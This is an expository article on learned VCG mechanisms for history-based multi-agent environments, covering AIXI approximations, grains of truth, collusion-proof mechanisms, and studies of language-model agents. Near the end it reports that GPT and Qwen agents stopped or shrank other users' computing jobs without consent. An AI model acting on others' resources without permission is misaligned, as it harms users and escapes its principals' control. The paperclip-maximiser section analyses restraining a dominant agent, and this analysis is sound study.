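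Since a full history never repeats, practical agents learn from a summary $\chi(h)$ instead. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), the first workable approximation of AIXI, described in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), used models in which the next observation depends on a variable number of recent steps. Later agents answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the history, such as "Did A use slot one?", and treat the answers as the state of an MDP. A decision tree could build $2^{2^D}$ models from $D$ such questions, which is more than four billion for five questions. One data structure can average all of them in time proportional to $D$.

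The summary can leave out relevant information, which is the problem that using the whole history was meant to solve. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it generally does, and that this is a source of bias. They write their questions in a logic expressive enough to describe any computable environment, so a good list of questions exists for each such environment, but the agent still has to find it.

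### Dynamic Hedge AIXI

The remedy that Yang-Zhao and colleagues propose is to let new models arrive while the agent is running, from a human operator or a separate program. Their agent, Dynamic Hedge AIXI, is a mixture of small MDPs, each with its own summary of the history. In the version for the protocol, the agent judges each model by how well it predicts rewards and payments:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i},\qquad \ell_i=-\log\rho_i(r_t,p_t).$$

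With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, this is the Bayesian rule above. A new model starts with its prior weight multiplied by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the agent's own total loss so far. This treats the new model as though it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture until then, so being added late doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The agent can also drop old models to save memory.

Suppose B's first model of the machine doesn't record who used slot one. If A used it in half of the runs, this model gives a probability of one half to each of B's possible rewards in slot two, 2 and 8. An operator then adds a model that records the previous user and predicts the reward almost perfectly. Each time B uses slot two, the old model's weight halves relative to the new one. If they start with equal weights, the new model is ahead by about 1,000 to 1 after ten uses. B can learn this only because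 someone thought to add a model that records the previous user.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues found that the agent adapted quickly to useful new models in experiments on controlling epidemics in contact networks. Those tests had a single agent and no mechanism. The agent's formula also needs a correction before the agent can be used in the protocol, because the learned valuation, as Ng and colleagues print it, subtracts the payment for the current step as well as those for later steps. An agent that followed it at the tunnel would report 10 instead of 100, which is the mistake Ng and colleagues warn against in their example. The formula also looks a fixed number of steps ahead, but the proof of honesty needs a fixed final date.

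### The grain of truth

The guarantee for mixtures requires the correct model to be among those the agent considers. When other agents are also learning, they are part of each agent's environment, so its models must include agents like them. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in a repeated game approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player plays its best response to its beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition on beliefs a grain of truth.

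Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other follows one of a family of plans: cooperate until some date, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. A player that expects its partner to defect at step 10 does best to defect at step 9, which is another plan in the same family. Each player's best response is therefore a plan the other considered possible. By contrast, if two rock-paper-scissors players each assume that the other plays fixed proportions, their beliefs have no grain of truth, because both are adapting.

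AIXI fails this test because it considers only computable environments, and another AIXI agent is not computable. The solution that Ng and colleagues cite, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), uses a theoretical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle for how likely any program is to produce a given output, including programs that use the oracle themselves. This could cause a contradiction if a program queried which of two outputs it was more likely to produce and then produced the other. The oracle avoids such contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. In this example, it gives each answer half the time, so the program produces each output half the time and both answers are consistent.

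*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and proves the case that Kalai and Lehrer posed, which the 2016 paper had not fully proved. Its class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't compute how close its approximation is.

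Ng and colleagues argue that Dynamic Hedge AIXI has a realistic chance of satisfying the condition, because new models keep arriving and the logic can express so much. A note announcing the revision, *Update on Social Cost of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2025), goes further and states that if the condition holds, a group of these agents will converge to a Nash equilibrium in general history-based environments.

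That is more than the theorems support. Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for ordinary Bayesian players only in repeated games whose rules the players know. In an unknown environment, such a player may consider exploration too risky and so never correct a wrong model. For example, if A's model wrongly predicted that slot one is worthless, A would report zero for it and never collect the evidence to correct the model. For unknown games, the proof requires Thompson sampling, in which a player occasionally samples one model according to its current weights and acts as though that model were true. Dynamic Hedge AIXI averages its models instead, so the proof does not cover it.

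An equilibrium may also be poor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that agents that converge in this way may still defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is an equilibrium too. A second-price auction also has equilibria in which the weaker bidder bids far below its value, so converging to equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will report honestly.

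### The fallback to correlated equilibrium

If the grain of truth is in doubt, Ng and colleagues suggest aiming for a correlated equilibrium, which allows the agents' choices to be linked. It is a distribution over joint actions in which an agent that knows its own part has no reason to do anything else. Agents can reach one without modelling each other, by keeping their swap regret low:

$$\max_{\omega}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\omega(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

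The rule $\omega$ replaces each action with another, such as bidding 6 whenever the agent had bid 4. Ordinary regret considers only rules that substitute the same action in every round. If each agent's average swap regret tends to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

An agent in the protocol that can assign any of 170 values to each of four joint actions has about 835 million possible reports at a single step. With older algorithms, learning time grows polynomially with the number of possible reports, but with two algorithms from 2024 it grows with the logarithm of that number, which is only about 20 here.

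However, these results assume that the agents play the same game many times, whereas in a history-based environment that never restarts they play it only once. An agent could treat each step as a new round, but its report at one step affects what is possible later, and swap regret calculated step by step ignores that effect. The fallback therefore suits environments that run in episodes, like the machine that the designer resets after each run.

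### How much generality is gained

The proof of honesty doesn't use the structure of the history, so the same argument works with "state" in place of "history". Conversely, dynamic VCG applies to a history-based environment if the designer treats the whole history as the state and the agents share a horizon or discount factor. Athey and Segal (2013) had already let payoffs depend on the whole history. The protocol's main contribution is to combine that generality with agents that have different final dates and learn in different ways.

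Agents can have different horizons, but the mechanism doesn't correct for the differences. If the treasure is 100 steps away and agent 1's horizon is 50, agent 1 reports zero and agent 2 gets the treasure without paying. Ng and colleagues cite Milgrom's theorem on unequal patience and leave a systematic study of different discount factors to future work.

This generality makes the valuations hard to compute, because there are soon too many possible histories to consider. Agents can use summaries of the history instead, but their reports are then only estimates, so the proof no longer applies as it stands. Ng and colleagues call their assumptions extreme and say that practical algorithms must drop them. They don't prove a limit on how much an agent could gain by lying when its own valuation, or everyone's, is slightly wrong. The mechanisms that learn VCG prices in an MDP do have such a limit,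 of order $T^{2/3}$.

Later work has mostly studied mechanism design and history-dependent environments separately. Leon and Etesami, for example, learn VCG prices for auctions but keep the Markov assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps the full history and extends reflective oracles to embedded agents, which are part of the environment they predict. These agents can form consistent predictions of one another, but the framework covers how they learn and plan, not how a designer should charge them.

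The paper's experiment doesn't test the general claim either. In its permit auction, each Q-learner's state is the number of permits each refinery has won. There are only 15 such states before the last batch is sold, and they contain everything that affects later profits. The agents submit single bids and use no mixtures, tree search or valuations of joint actions. A more informative test could use an environment where the obvious record is incomplete, such as the machine without a note of its previous user. It would give the same data to agents with and without access to the longer history, and measure total value, payments and the gain from lying.

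## Enforcement, money and identity, and the case of language-model agents

The history-based protocol allows almost any environment, but it assumes that agents act only through the mechanism, that they care about its payments, and that each is a single known party. A better model of the environment can't remove these assumptions, because they are about the agents and the designer's power over them.

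### When agents can act outside the mechanism

In the protocol, agents only submit reports, and the designer acts for them. An agent that could draw from the well directly would have no reason to report anything or pay the charge. Ng and colleagues concede that there is no fundamental way to impose VCG on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose, and that their approach would not work on agents "in the wild". Song similarly notes that many decentralised systems have no central authority to enforce a mechanism. He proposes instead to train agents to cooperate by learning to judge one another's reputations.

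Enforcement can be simple on a platform. A cloud provider, for example, can refuse to start a job until the customer has paid. But it can't charge an agent for harm the agent causes elsewhere with the computing time it bought.

### The paperclip argument

Ng and colleagues nevertheless argue that social costs could restrain a paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all available resources into them. The argument has six premises:

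1. Several powerful agents share the environment.
2. Making more paperclips and preventing this are mutually exclusive, so a mechanism can choose between them.
3. Each further batch is worth less to the maker than the last.
4. As production grows, each further batch harms the others more, so they value stopping it more.
5. Something makes the maker bear these costs, either explicit rules or the laws of nature.
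6. No agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's.

Suppose the $k$th batch is worth $100/k$ to the maker and costs the others a combined $6k$. The fourth batch is worth 25 and costs 24, so VCG allows it. The fifth is worth 20 and costs 30, so production stops after four batches.

The third premise is doubtful, because a paperclip maximiser might value the millionth batch as much as the first. The argument can still hold without it, but the others lose more. If every batch is worth 100 to the maker, production stops after 16 batches instead of 4, and the others' total loss is 816 instead of 60.

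The sixth premise matters more. If everything the others have is worth 5,000 to them, they can lose at most 5,000 from any batch. A maker that values every batch at 10,000 and can afford the payments therefore wins every decision until nothing is left. VCG would be working as designed, since it maximises total value and the maker's values dominate the total. Ng and colleagues accept that social controls fail in an environment this lopsided, which they say could arise by design, by accident or gradually as early advantages grow. They add that preventing it will probably take further controls, such as partial lotteries.

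Even when agents are on equal terms, the victims may have to pay. If the fifth batch harms only one agent, that agent's report decides the outcome, and the pivot rule charges it the 20 that the maker loses by stopping. If 30 agents would lose 1 each, no single report decides the outcome, so nobody pays. Agents must also foresee the harm, because an agent whose horizon ends before the harm occurs will report no loss.

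The fifth premise raises the question of enforcement again. Physical limits and resistance from other agents may slow the maker down, but they don't ensure that the side with more to lose will win. The argument therefore supports preventing any agent from becoming dominant more than it supports relying on prices once one has.

### Payments need a common scale

VCG adds up the agents' values, so the values must all be in the same unit, normally money. This favours rich agents, who can offer more for something they need less. Payments affect a learning program's behaviour only if its reward includes them. Otherwise, the program will overuse the well whatever the charge. Tewolde and colleagues note that agents often can't transfer value at all, for example when an item has sentimental value only to its owner.

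Even when everyone values money equally, the designer may have to supply some of it. Suppose a seller has an item worth 6 to it, and a buyer values the item at 10. Under the usual pivot rule, the buyer pays 6, while the seller gives up the item and gets nothing, because that rule never pays anyone. Ng and colleagues therefore choose the free term $h_i$ so that nobody pays if there is no trade. When trade happens, the payments are

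$$p_{\text{buyer}}=0-(-6)=6,\qquad p_{\text{seller}}=0-10=-10.$$

The buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10. Each gains 4, and the designer has to add 4.

This subsidy always equals the gain from trade, so the designer pays most for the most valuable trades. Each side's price depends only on the other's report, so neither gains by misreporting, but this leaves a gap between the two prices. A fixed price of 8 would close the gap and still give neither side a reason to misreport, but a buyer who values the item at 7 and a seller who values it at 6 would then fail to trade. The designer could also buy the item, then auction it to both parties. In the example, the auction would raise 6, so the designer would break even only if it had paid exactly 6, and it doesn't know the seller's value.

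### One bidder under two names

The VCG proof also assumes a fixed set of agents, although anyone can run a second copy of a program under another name. Suppose a seller offers two items. One bidder wants only the pair and bids 10 for it, while another values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

Now suppose the second bidder enters under two names, and each name bids 10 for a different item. The two bids add up to 20, which beats the rival's bid of 10 for the pair, so each name wins its item. Without the first name, the highest total value the others could report would be 10, either from the rival getting the pair or from the second name getting its item. With the first name present, the second name still gets its item, worth a reported 10. The first name doesn't reduce the others' total, so it pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. The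 bidder gets the pair for free, although the rival values it more, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to zero.

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't cover an agent that submits two reports. Two separate bidders could use the same trick by agreeing to bid 10 each, so a bidder with a false name can collude without a partner. The seller could prevent this by auctioning the pair only as a bundle, but then couldn't split the items when different bidders valued them most.

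In the strongest model of collusion, colluders act as a single bidder and freely exchange items and money. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) calls auction design under this model notoriously difficult and notes that earlier work often weakened the model, for example by limiting how many bidders could collude.

### Guarantees against collusion

*A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, addresses collusion with the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. Each honest agent $i$ is guaranteed an expected total payoff of $C_i$, even if all the others coordinate against it. These guarantees add up to $W$, the highest total payoff the whole group can expect. Endre Csóka had developed related ideas in *Efficient Teamwork*, first released in 2006, which warns that the dynamic pivot mechanism is very vulnerable to collusion. Ng and colleagues adapted the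 Guaranteed Utility Mechanism for history-based environments.

This removes the reward for collusion. Suppose the agents in a coalition $S$ collude and everyone else is honest. The honest agents get at least their guarantees, so the coalition can expect at most

$$W-\sum_{j\notin S}C_j=\sum_{i\in S}C_i,$$

which its members could have secured by being honest. VCG gave the honest rival in the two-item auction no such protection, and its gain fell from 2 to zero. The guarantees also mean that every Nash equilibrium gives each agent exactly $C_i$ on average, so there are no worse equilibria to avoid.

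The original mechanism requires independent private information, and the designer must know every agent's starting situation. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) lets agents report their starting situations, but its guarantees are lower. For a single item, an agent's guarantee is what it would expect from an efficient allocation if everyone's values followed the same distribution as its own. In one example, the first agent's value is uniformly distributed between 2 and 14, the second's between 5 and 11, and the third's is always 8. Their guarantees are 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, which add up to 9.5 out of a possible 9.94.

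Csóka also gives a version without money for items that are allocated repeatedly. Virtual balances replace payments, and an agent that overdraws its balance too far gets nothing in later rounds. The guarantees improve slowly with the number of rounds. The first agent's guarantee is only about 1.4 per round over 1,000 rounds and 3.5 over a million.

An agent can still profit from using false names, however, because the guarantees depend on the number of agents $n$. Csóka's formula gives an agent whose value is always 8 a guarantee of $8/n$, which is 2.67 with three agents. If that agent enters under two names, the mechanism counts four agents and guarantees each name 2, for a total of 4. The first agent's guarantee falls from 3.67 to 2.9. A mechanism that resists collusion among known agents therefore still needs identity checks.

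### Whether language models have stable preferences

People increasingly delegate bookings, purchases and computing jobs to language models. For the theory to apply, such an agent needs a value for each outcome that doesn't depend on how the question is worded. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), six models decided whether to accept sums from €0.10 to €1,000 in exchange for an inconvenience to their user. Switching the prompt from English to another language almost always raised the amount they required, by up to two orders of magnitude.

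*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that VCG fails for language models, because a prompt can change an agent's preferences so that an honest report does worse than a lie. But VCG remains truthful for any fixed valuation. The problem is that the agent's valuation may not match its user's. Suppose an item is worth 10 to the user and the best rival bid is 7. If odd wording leads the agent to report 5, the user misses a gain of 3, which no payment rule can correct. The user can help by stating the value outright, although some models in the auction tests in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* misreported even a value they had been given.

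### Whether payments change what models do

Asking models which outcomes they prefer doesn't reveal what will motivate them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this on persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The models had ranked possible outcomes coherently in pairwise comparisons, but offering them outcomes they preferred didn't improve their work, even when they could reason first. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality of the work, so the test could detect differences.

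Payments have a clearer effect when the instructions tell the models to count them. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and the models cooperated far more with voluntary contracts than without them. Contracts scored 0.80. Among the methods without payments, repeated play with the same partner scored 0.59 on the same scale. When partners changed, showing each player its partner's recent games scored 0.32, and adding the games of earlier partners lowered this to 0.23.

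Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller reputation system, so equilibrium theory alone could not have predicted these differences. When they simulated users switching to models that earned more, the result for repeated play rose to 0.99, which suggests that its weak first result was partly due to the less capable models included at the start.

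Language models don't always respond to payoffs as people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token a player contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four. People usually start by contributing about half and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models also didn't defect in the last round when told it was the last. These were small models from 2024, so stronger ones may behave differently. Teo cites a benchmark in which 25 models did defect in the last round.

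### Learning during deployment

The no-regret results assume that agents adjust as they gain experience. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can adjust only through the text it receives or the notes it keeps. Teo found no sign that the Qwen models revised their beliefs between rounds.

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In a simulation where 20 agents bid for 100 tasks over 50 rounds, tasks increasingly went to agents with the right skills. But the system also kept reputation scores and passed over poor performers, so the agents' own learning may explain only part of the improvement.

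When many agents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led nearly all of them to take the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

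This outcome is far from a Nash equilibrium, so a toll based on equilibrium behaviour could have been badly wrong. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't converge on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing messages on whole populations of agents, which matters to any designer who influences behaviour by giving out information.

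### One agent per user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single "coordinator" agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios in four environments. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message one another.

| Environment | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team | Team with the best remedy |
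|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the optimum | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

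The remedy in the first two environments was a team leader with instructions about which work mattered most, and in the clinic it was stricter booking instructions for every agent.

The shared budget resembles the well, but inactivity was a bigger problem than overuse. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Larger teams also scored worse partly because they spent tokens on work they never finished. A charge for using the budget might discourage that waste, but it wouldn't make an idle agent act.

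GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Episodes where this happened usually had higher total scores. A VCG mechanism could also have moved capacity to more valuable jobs, but it would have charged the owners of those jobs for the harm to other users.

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message reached its context before it committed in only 47–67% of episodes. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the episodes it had previously failed, compared with 46% when they reran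 those episodes without it. The platform could enforce the rule because it controlled the checkout, and no payment was necessary.

These results favour central coordination, but they don't show whether it can cope with dishonest users. The coordinator received each user's request directly, and the scripted users never exaggerated. Real researchers who knew that urgent jobs came first might call all their jobs urgent.

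VCG payments could discourage this, but only if the coordinator found the best plan. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes a simulated market in which 90 agents competed for computing resources under VCG payments. When the designer didn't compute the allocation exactly, a search found profitable misreports in all ten runs. The coordinators in the shared-budget test reached only 64% and 32% of the optimum, so VCG payments based on their plans could give users a new reason to lie.
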